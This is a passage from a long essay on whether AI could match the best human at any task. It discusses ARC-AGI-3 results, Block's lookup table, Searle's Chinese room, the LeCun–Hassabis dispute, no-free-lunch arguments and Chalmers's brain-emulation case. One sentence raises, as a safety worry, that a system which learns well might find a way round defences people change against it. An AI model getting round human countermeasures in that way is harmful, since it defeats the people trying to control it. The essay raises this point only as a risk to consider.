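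Later models have done about as well. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also listed the September GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these figures should be compared with Astra's result on the adapter rather than its 62.7%.

### Do current methods learn?

In April 2026 the foundation still held in its paper that the reasoning of AI models is tied to what they know from training, whereas human reasoning is not. Before the launch, ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games the AI won. Astra's results disproved that expectation within six months. Current methods can work out unfamiliar rules from a little experience, at least in small games with fixed rules, and they usually need fewer moves than the people who set the baseline.

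This doesn't settle how intelligent the models are by Chollet's own definition. Counting moves measures experience within a game, but his formula also divides by priors. Before its first game, a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text, and perhaps on many similar games. Counting the relevant knowledge from that training would lower the model's score by an amount nobody knows how to measure. Human players also start with decades of experience and whatever evolution built into their brains.

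Training aimed at this type of game may explain some of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. The pattern doesn't prove that such training took place, and it concerns Opus 5 rather than the models that later scored close to 100%.

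Success on one version of ARC also doesn't guarantee success on the next. ARC Prize lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, at 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the third. One would expect this drop if some of the model's skill at grid puzzles came from training data or built-in knowledge rather than an ability to learn, though the games in the third version may also be harder.

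Astra is also expensive to run. It scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. Human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's formula leaves out such costs, although he says a different version could include computing or energy.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended. That caution is fair, but anyone who still says that current methods can't learn efficiently now has to name a harder kind of learning and test for it. The scores also don't show that AI matches the best human, because the baseline comes from ordinary players.

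### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case, a machine that could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. Suppose a conversation can be up to 100 words long, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. With 10,000 choices for each word, there are about 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Programmers go through all the possible conversations and store the sensible ones. When you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

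You couldn't tell this machine from a person within the 100 words. But Block thought it has no intelligence of its own, because everything clever in its replies comes from the programmers who chose which conversations to keep. His machine is like Chollet's lookup program with no gaps to fill.

Block's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the table. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the table only has to be conceivable. If outputs alone make something intelligent, the table is intelligent. Someone who defines intelligence as task ability can accept this odd result because the definition is useful elsewhere, but they can't say that the definition captures everything people mean by the word.

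Block's table also affects the argument about matching the best human. For any task with a limited number of possible questions, there is a table that lists the best person's answer to each. Mathematically, then, a program that matches the best human at such a task always exists, however brains work. But a program too large for the universe can never run, so its existence has no practical use. The claim about the brain makes the conclusion interesting. A brain fits inside a skull, so a program that reproduced its behaviour should need far fewer than 10^400 entries.

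### Searle's room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe in reply, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle argues that a computer does nothing more than the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

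The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question, since the memorised program might understand Chinese even if the man running it doesn't.

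Another reply is that the program could simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle responds by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, in which each valve corresponds to a connection between neurons. He thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Others find this less obvious, because we have no experience of a network of pipes that behaves like a brain.

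This reply shows how far Searle and Block differ. Block objects to the way the table produces its answers, so he could accept a machine that produced them much as people do. A brain emulation would be a strong candidate. Searle would reject the emulation too, but he grants that the answers are correct, so he could accept that a machine might match the best human at every task and still deny that it understood anything.

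### Do language models already have general intelligence?

This old disagreement returned in 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that large language models (LLMs) already have general intelligence. They look for breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. In the university's account of their argument, Johnson quotes Chen as saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

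Much of their case is that AI shouldn't have to meet requirements that people don't meet either. No individual knows everything or can do every kind of mental work. People have false memories, so producing false statements doesn't disqualify models. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, which suggests that intelligence doesn't require physical skill.

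The four then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation of the kind Turing had in mind, and Johnson mentions a separate study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is more than we ask of most people. They also disagree with Chollet by treating speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of it.

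The philosopher Edward Feser replies that their definition assumes what they need to prove. If general intelligence is strong performance in many areas, then evidence of strong performance is enough to show that a system has it. But someone who agrees with Searle rejects that definition, so more evidence of performance, such as olympiad medals, will not persuade them.

The San Diego authors answer that we judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. This argument shifts the burden of proof to critics, but Chollet's point about chess weakens it. We can infer a lot from a person's performance because we know roughly how people come to perform well. We know much less about language models, and Bergen himself says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. Even someone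 who doesn't share Searle's view of programs can therefore doubt that a medal is the same evidence of intelligence in a machine as in a person. Evidence about learning, such as the results on ARC-AGI-3, helps address this doubt but does not answer Searle.

Even if the four are right, their conclusion is weaker than the claim that AI could match the best human at any task. They compare models with individual people, and no individual comes close to matching the best human at every task.

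### Why learning matters to people who care only about outputs

People who worry about the risks of AI can stay out of most of this dispute because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a machine's effects depend on what it can do. If Searle's room gave correct medical advice, patients would recover whether or not anything in the room understood medicine.

This answers Searle, at least for practical purposes, but the process still matters for predicting what an AI will do from what it has done so far. Two systems can have identical records, one because it stored the answers and the other because it can work them out, and then behave quite differently when the situation changes. Block's machine has no response at the 101st word. OpenAI Five beat champions and then lost to ordinary players who tried something unexpected.

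The difference matters for safety as well as usefulness. A system that could only repeat stored answers probably couldn't cope if people changed their defences against it, but one that learned well might find a way round the new defences.

The functional definition can cover most of this. "Learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as possible" is itself a task, and some person is the best at it. An AI that matched the best human at any task would have to match that person too, so a store of old answers would not be enough. Chalmers's version also rules out relying on stored answers, because it counts what a system would do as well as what it has done. The definition does not include Chollet's discount for prior knowledge. A machine that learned new games quickly because it had already played millions of others would get full credit for its speed. That seems right if the aim is to predict what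 the machine could do in the world.

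## Intelligence as many separate abilities

Some critics agree that intelligence is about achieving goals but deny that it is a single quantity. They think a system can be good at chess or at driving, but that it has no overall level of intelligence. If they are right, it may make no sense to say that an AI is more intelligent than every human.

### Pinker's gadgets

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker makes this case. He defines intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they also added up an agent's results over many environments to get one score. Pinker thinks we can't call anything intelligent until we specify the goal and the environment. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose,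 and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules.

Pinker adds that a system's goals have to come from outside it, and that no physical system can know every law of its world in full detail. He infers that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", so he expects better and better gadgets rather than an all-purpose superintelligence. He sees no reason to care whether the best self-driving system could also look after a baby.

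Pinker doesn't think human genius is all-purpose either. When Aaronson offered a simulated, sped-up Einstein as an example of superintelligence, Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He cited Einstein's claim in the early 1950s that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubts that we would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds rather than years.

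He is right that we can't judge a strategy without knowing its goal, but that doesn't mean every goal needs its own intelligence. A coach who knows how to win a basketball game also knows how to lose one without making it obvious, and could probably adapt to college rules in a week. How far one ability helps with another is a question of fact that we can't settle by definition.

The prediction about gadgets also looks weaker than it did in 2022. Pinker said then that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show what it could do. People now use its successors for both, and for programming and mathematics, a wider range of tasks than one would expect from a gadget.

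### Superpowers

The two continued the debate in a second post by Aaronson, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where Pinker compares superintelligence with the "superpowers" of comic books. Anyone can define superpowers as flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and would recognise Superman, but no single kind of body produces all these abilities. Real machines fly, take X-rays and lift heavy loads using different technologies, and a general theory of superpowers wouldn't help anyone build them. Pinker thinks "intelligence" likewise lumps together many different mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching. He accepts the general factor as a measure of how people differ, but considers it irrelevant to AI.

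Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone superintelligence, but argues that he doesn't need one because we could recognise such intelligence if we saw it. His example is a system whose understanding exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's.

Whether such a system could exist is then a question about the physical world. The laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, even though one would also be easy to recognise. Aaronson sees no law that rules out superintelligence, and he thinks people who regard the mind as physical can't easily dismiss the possibility of a machine that does everything important better than we do.

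He also imagines a 19th-century sceptic who hears about computers and asks why anyone would expect one device to send messages, play music, store books and do difficult sums, as if a single "superpower" lay behind them all. The sceptic would have been wrong because these are all ways of processing information, whereas flying and seeing X-rays have much less in common. If the brain is a computer of some kind, as step 2 of the argument suggests, our mental abilities are more like the uses of a computer than like Superman's powers. Pinker could still reply that a computer that can run every program needs someone to write the programs, and that each may take years of separate work.

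Pinker replies by comparing such a machine to nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people predicted in the 1960s. They are physically possible, but they would be very difficult to make and hardly worth having. He suspects the same is true of a machine that surpasses humans at everything. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will build one, even if it is possible. Aaronson thinks much of this part of their disagreement is about timescale.

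### Kelly's squirrel

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further than Pinker and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He points out that we have tests for many kinds of animal thinking but no single measurement that would rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less intelligent than we are in other ways. Kelly compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old belief that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top.

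Kelly also argues from engineering that improving a design in one respect usually makes it worse in another, so nothing can be the best at everything. A mind that did many jobs, like a Swiss Army knife, would do none of them very well. He predicts that machines will exceed us in many ways but that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task.

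This prediction is hard to reconcile with his claim about meaning. If it can be true or false that some entity does everything better than we do, then "better than humans at everything" must mean something. It means being better at each task, which doesn't require a ladder. Kelly's animal examples show that we often can't rank two minds, because each is better at something. But some pairs can still be ranked, since a mind that beat the squirrel at finding acorns and at everything else would rank above it on any sensible measure.

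The engineering argument is stronger, but it compares a generalist with specialists. A Swiss Army knife is a worse saw than a carpenter's saw, but it cuts wood much better than bare hands. An AI might be worse than a specialised program at every task and still outperform the best human at each one.

### Three assumptions

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) rejects a single scale of intelligence, as Kelly does, but it traces the idea of such a scale to a wider view of intelligence that makes three assumptions.

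- Intelligence belongs to individuals.
- It is general, so it is a capacity to perform tasks in any context.
- We can measure every intelligence on one scale.

Barack and Jaegle deny all three. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as in step 1, but they think it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other people. This is because an agent that does a task well in one context may fail in another. They compare the agent and its context to a simple circuit, in which a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb only together.

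Most of this is compatible with the argument that AI could match the best human. If the best surgeon's results are partly due to a trained team and a well-equipped operating theatre, the AI should have equivalent support in a fair comparison. The argument doesn't depend on the other two assumptions either, since it starts with one program for each task and compares scores only within a task.

But Barack and Jaegle also say that comparing individuals is difficult at best and may be incoherent, because each has adapted to its own niche. If that were true even within a single task, we could never say that an AI matched the best human at anything. That conclusion seems too strong for tasks with clear results, such as diagnosing patients.

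### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing intelligence on a single scale. They criticise what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow abilities to human level and then to superintelligence.

We could list every type of task, give each a weight and combine the results into one number, but someone else could do this differently and have an equally good claim to be measuring general intelligence. The ranking depends on how we combine the scores as well as on the weights. Suppose that system P scores 10, 10 and 1 on three tasks, and system Q scores 6 on each. P has the higher average, at 7 to 6. If we multiply the scores instead, so that a serious weakness counts heavily, Q wins by 216 to 100. Both methods are reasonable, and we can't work out which to use by examining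 P or Q.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that taking humans as the standard doesn't help, because humans are also good at some things and very bad at others. People learn languages easily but can hold very little in working memory. They also depend on their surroundings, since a person at the bottom of the sea is as helpless as a language model on a server in the desert with no power.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose calling human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than both because it didn't evolve and has a completely different structure. They expect AI to keep an uneven profile, with some abilities far above ours but also mistakes that few people would make.

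The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, concludes from this that AI could become superintelligent without first becoming humanlike. She warns that people who expect the humanlike stage first may not notice how capable AI has become.

Uneven abilities also affect how we should read tests. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. The errors therefore suggest that the programs use an unfamiliar method, not that they understand nothing, as critics have claimed. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what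 else an AI can do.

This is good advice for judging an AI's abilities as a whole. It helps less with the claim that an AI has matched the best human at every task, because one task on which the AI does worse refutes that claim. A program that misreads altered road signs that a careful driver would read correctly is worse than the driver at reading those signs, even if there is a good explanation for its mistakes.

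Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that humans will probably remain better than machines at some things as long as our "architecture" differs from theirs. A brain emulation might not meet that condition, because it would copy much of our architecture, and its intelligence would be familiar even though it ran on an unfamiliar machine. They are forecasting what AI will be like, and they could be right even if an AI could exist that is no worse than humans at anything.

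### LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers had a similar dispute in public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, where good play requires looking through a huge number of possible continuations and we don't have the memory to do it.

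Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". He considered it remarkable that people could invent chess, aircraft and modern science at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made us good at whatever helped our ancestors survive. We find walking easy and chess hard, although chess is much easier for a computer than walking is. They ask whether the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess. He is excellent by human standards, but it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better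 than he does. Some animals can also do things well that we can't, such as finding their way by echoes.

These examples show that human abilities are more uneven than they feel to us, but they don't count against the possibility of AI that matches the best human at any task. If the best human is poor at chess by any objective standard, that human is easier for a machine to match.

### No free lunch

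Both sides refer to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. To see why, suppose the weather on each of three days is either sunny or rainy. Two forecasters see the first two days and have to predict the third. Sam always predicts the same weather as the day before, and Olga always predicts the opposite.

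| Weather on the three days | Sam | Olga |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun, sun | Right | Wrong |
| Sun, sun, rain | Wrong | Right |
| Sun, rain, sun | Wrong | Right |
| Sun, rain, rain | Right | Wrong |
| Rain, sun, sun | Right | Wrong |
| Rain, sun, rain | Wrong | Right |
| Rain, rain, sun | Wrong | Right |
| Rain, rain, rain | Right | Wrong |

Each is right four times out of eight, and so is any other forecaster who sees only the first two days, because the same two days are followed by sun in one pattern and rain in another. A forecaster can do better than chance only where some of the eight patterns are more common than others, and only by making an assumption that suits the place. Sam will do well where the weather tends to stay the same.

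*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. You learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit what you have seen, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, though most people would guess that the rule turns 0 into 0. You can't choose among these rules by looking at which kinds of rule were correct in the past without assuming that future problems resemble past ones.

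Every successful learner starts with some assumption that it didn't get from its data, but one assumption could serve many tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a very broad one, which is to prefer rules that a short program could produce, given the information already available. No computer could follow their ideal method exactly, but they cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly follow it. They also think a similar bias toward simplicity helped evolution get started, since simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than complicated ones.

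Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that covers everything a computer could compute. They are right that nothing could do well at all of it. But the theorem applies to brains as much as to computers, and an emulation of a brain would start with the same assumptions as the brain. The theorem therefore can't show that machines must fall short of people.

### Time, memory and energy

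Hassabis accepts that any real system must specialise to some extent because its resources are finite. But he says the brain and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He calls them "general" because in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues take "universal" intelligence to mean something stronger, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

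They reply that it isn't obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, and that it wouldn't matter much if they were, because people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

With enough paper, a patient person could follow the instructions of a chess program by hand and play better than Carlsen. But if each move required looking at a million positions, and the person spent a minute on each position, a single move would take almost two years. Hassabis is right that a person could play this way in principle, and LeCun is right that it would be impractical.

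Hassabis's argument is also weak because being able to run every program is different from being able to find the right one. Almost any laptop would be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, but a laptop with no learning software doesn't learn anything. If people are general learners, the evidence is what they have learned and invented, which Hassabis also mentions, rather than the theory of computation.

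The point about the tiny fraction of possible problems is weak too. Most possible problems have no pattern, like a long list of coin tosses, and the only way to solve them is to memorise the answers. Every physical system fails at nearly all of them, so this failure can't distinguish specialised minds from general ones. Chess supports LeCun better because its rules are short and people are still bad at it.

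Goldfeder and colleagues also present an argument about energy as a restatement of the theorem, although the theorem doesn't mention energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, which was built specifically to predict protein structures.

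This is reasonable advice for an engineer with a fixed budget, but it has two gaps as an argument against general AI. First, what a system learns for one task can help with others, so ten tasks may need much less than ten times the resources of one. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that learning related tasks together can help, but that unrelated tasks can also interfere. Second, a system can beat the best human without being the best possible specialist. By their own account, beating Carlsen doesn't take much, so a generalist could do it with a small share of its resources.

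### Adaptability as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". They define it as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. Their view is close to Chollet's, but they object that he calls this ability general and uses people as the benchmark.

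They argue that a good definition has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the usual definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these requirements. For example, they call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because it covers every computable environment. They call the one in *A Definition of AGI* inconsistent because it claims to describe general intelligence but uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and OpenAI's hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

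Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition has some of the same problems. One system might learn new games in minutes but take months to learn new languages, while another does the reverse. We can't say which adapts faster overall without deciding how much games and languages matter, so speed of learning doesn't give a single scale either. The definition also refers to useful tasks, and they leave open what counts as useful.

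Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is close to the conclusion they might seem to oppose. They require a goal to be possible in theory, so they must think AI could exceed humans at any task humans can do. This differs slightly from thinking that one AI could match the best human at every task. A talented student might be able to become a leading surgeon or a leading pianist but not both, because she has only one lifetime to practise. Similarly, an adaptable AI might be able to learn any skill but not hold them all at once. Goldfeder and colleagues say they don't require it to master the whole range of human skills.

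But people can copy an AI, unlike the student, so they could train one copy as a surgeon and another as a pianist and connect the two. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend building the strongest specialists and combining them into larger systems where necessary. If such a combination counts as one AI, they have described a way to carry out step 4. If it doesn't, their disagreement with the argument is about what counts as one AI.

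### How much is about words?

Much of the quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis comes from their different uses of "general". LeCun denies that people are good at everything, which Hassabis never claimed. Hassabis says that people can learn a vast range of things, and LeCun's paper says that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of arguing about semantics. They answer that a field should name its goal accurately, because researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. This is a fair point about research strategy, but a better name wouldn't change what machines can do.

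Hassabis and LeCun agree more about current technology than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January both men said today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. They differ more about what comes next. The Decoder later reported that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, whereas LeCun had called people who expected it in a year or two delusional. These statements don't strictly conflict, since AGI could arrive after two years but within five.

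Researchers disagree about how to build capable AI. LeCun and his co-authors expect a collection of specialists to beat a single generalist that uses the same resources. Researchers could test this by comparing the two on a wide range of tasks. The result would depend largely on whether learning one task makes a system better or worse at others. Pinker's argument depends on the same question, because his gadgets would stay separate only if skill at one goal added little skill at others.

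## Whether a computer could do what a brain does

Pinker and LeCun doubt that one machine will ever do everything well, but neither claims that the brain does something no machine could do. Other critics do claim this, and so reject step 2 of the argument, that a computer could in principle reproduce a brain's behaviour. If they are right, there may be no program as good as the best mathematician or the best translator.

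### The emulation argument

Chalmers defends the possibility of AI with three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries. Someone who only wants to show that AI is possible can drop the dates and weaken the second premise to the claim that it is possible to emulate the brain.

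Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense. Every organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. The premise that the brain is a machine doesn't imply that anyone designed it or that it resembles a computer.

The second premise follows from two claims about physics. The first is that a simulation can follow the smallest physical processes as closely as we like. The second is that a simulation that follows them closely enough will emulate any machine made up of them.

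A simulation stores numbers that describe a system at one moment, uses the laws that govern the system to work out the numbers a moment later, and repeats. Suppose a cup of tea at 80°C stands in a room at 20°C and loses heat at a rate of 10% of the difference per minute. A simulation with one-minute steps gives a temperature of 68.6°C after two minutes. Half-minute steps give 68.9°C, and six-second steps give 69.1°C, which is correct to one decimal place. Simulating a brain would involve the same procedure with vastly more numbers.

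Such a simulation produces behaviour because the brain controls behaviour through physical signals. People speak and write when signals from the brain reach their muscles. If the simulated signals are close to the real ones, a voice synthesiser connected to them will produce much the same speech.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and dispositions to behave, and a brain emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour. Searle and Block would object that such a system might have no mind, but the premise does not claim that it has one.

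### Why approximate behaviour is enough

No simulation would follow a real brain exactly. Small differences can grow, so an emulation of a mathematician would soon think different thoughts from the mathematician herself. Weather simulations similarly can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but they can produce realistic storms and seasons.

An emulation only needs to be realistic in this second way. If you ask it to prove a theorem, you want a good proof, and it doesn't matter whether it uses the same words as the mathematician it emulates, since she would have worded the proof differently herself after a bad night's sleep.

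Chalmers's "AI" only has to match an average human, and matching the best human is harder. A slightly inaccurate copy of a great mathematician might be only a good one. But living brains are noisy and lose cells, and great mathematicians still keep their talent from one day to the next, so their skill must survive a fair amount of random disturbance. Systematic errors could be worse. A few glasses of wine change a brain only slightly, but they can make a mathematician get a proof wrong. The skill's tolerance of random disturbance is still good reason to think that an imperfect copy could keep it, though this doesn't tell us how much detail the copy would need.

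### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers has a second argument that doesn't involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people should be able to produce it too, and much faster, because they can plan. For example, they might evolve a population of programs by varying them and keeping the ones that perform best.

Someone could reply that evolution had supernatural help, or that it needed a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers therefore gives a more careful version that starts from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". People who believe in divine intervention will reject that premise, but those who accept it will find the conclusion harder to reject.

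Evolution might also have been extraordinarily lucky to produce intelligence. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because any species that wonders how it evolved must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if it failed to on a trillion others. Such luck would be a good reason to doubt that we could repeat the process quickly, but even a very lucky success shows that the result is possible.

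The evolutionary argument has a different limitation. Evolution made brains out of cells, which shows that matter can be intelligent, but not that a computer can be. The argument still needs the claim that a computer could reproduce what the cells do.

### A simulated Einstein

Aaronson gave a concrete version of the emulation argument in his debate with Pinker. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in any situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover relativity. Aaronson chose a copy of Einstein, rather than something with better insight, because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible. Einstein existed, so we know that a physical system can have his abilities.

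The AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson says this assumes the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. If we care only about outputs, we can assume less, namely that the processes behind Einstein's behaviour are computable. A computer can simulate a storm although a storm isn't a computation, and it might simulate a brain even if thinking isn't a computation either.

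Aaronson's argument doesn't require a scan of Einstein's brain. Nobody knows the brain's detailed structure, though he suggests that we might have known it if the pathologist who took the brain had used cold formaldehyde instead of warm. A safe still has a combination after the only person who knew it has died. Similarly, if Einstein's brain was computable, some program would simulate it, even if nobody can ever find out which one.

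The simulated Einstein would have different experiences from the real one. Aaronson gives him a comfortable simulated study and lets him talk to human physicists, who can do experiments for him. Aaronson then adds simulations of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen. This collection is close to the idea in step 4 of the argument, except that it has an emulated person for each task instead of a separate program.

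Pinker objected that nobody is reconstructing the connections in Einstein's brain, and that current AI doesn't think as Einstein did, by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations. Both points concern how researchers are building AI. Aaronson doesn't expect them to build it by copying people, just as engineers didn't build aircraft by copying birds. He thinks the Einstein example makes superintelligence an engineering question, and he accepts that someone could consistently believe it is still thousands of years away.

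### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. They relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any program that can prove at least the basic statements of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "this program never proves this statement". If the program proved it, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict the statement. So if the program is consistent (never contradicts itself), it can't prove the statement, and the statement is true.

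Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out Lucas's argument and a version that follows Penrose.

1. Suppose that a program M can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement, G(M), that M can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G(M) is true.
4. So she can prove something that M can't, which contradicts the first step.
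5. The same reasoning works for any program, so no program is equivalent to her.

The statements in Penrose's version are about whether a computation ever stops. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Either it will stop or it will run for ever, whether or not anyone can prove which. Lucas and Penrose therefore don't need any mysterious idea of mathematical truth.

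The weak point is the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that if M is consistent, then G(M) is true. M can prove that too. To conclude that G(M) is true, she has to know that M is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent program of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Since M is supposed to be equivalent to her own mathematical reasoning, she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent, and it is hard to see how she could.

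Mathematicians have been wrong about whether their axioms are consistent. Gottlob Frege built a system of arithmetic on axioms that he thought were truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out a contradiction. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among the specialists concerned about claims that assume human thinking is infallible.

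A defender of Lucas can reply that mathematicians are justifiably confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. They are, but they understand ordinary arithmetic. A program equivalent to all of someone's mathematical reasoning might involve billions of connections between simulated neurons, and she wouldn't recognise it as a description of herself. She could then see that the Gödel statements of many simpler programs are true without being able to see that her own program's is.

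People have limits of the same kind. For example, Lucas can't assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself, though the rest of us can see that it is true. We wouldn't conclude that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

Even if the argument worked, every Gödel statement could still be proved by some program. For any program M, it is easy to write another that proves G(M), by adding G(M) to M's axioms. But the argument would threaten the claim that one AI could match the best human at every task, because that AI would have a Gödel statement of its own. To beat it, a person would have to understand the AI's whole program well enough to know that it never contradicts itself. An AI that sometimes made mistakes in mathematics, as people do, might not be consistent, and then Gödel's theorem wouldn't limit it in this way.

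### Penrose's uncomputable physics

Penrose argues that brains can do something no computer can because they rely on quantum processes that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce.

Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't support Penrose's argument, because a computer can in principle work out what the theory predicts for a system of limited size, though it may take an impractically long time. Quantum computers would be much faster at some problems, but they couldn't compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory couldn't. Penrose therefore appeals to undiscovered physics that he expects to connect quantum mechanics with gravity.

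Physicists don't have an accepted theory of how quantum mechanics and general relativity fit together, and the correct one may not be computable. But Penrose's claim also requires this unknown physics to affect how neurons behave, and there is no good evidence that it does. His main reason for expecting it is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so the case for uncomputable physics in the brain is only as strong as that argument.

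### Dreyfus on skill without rules

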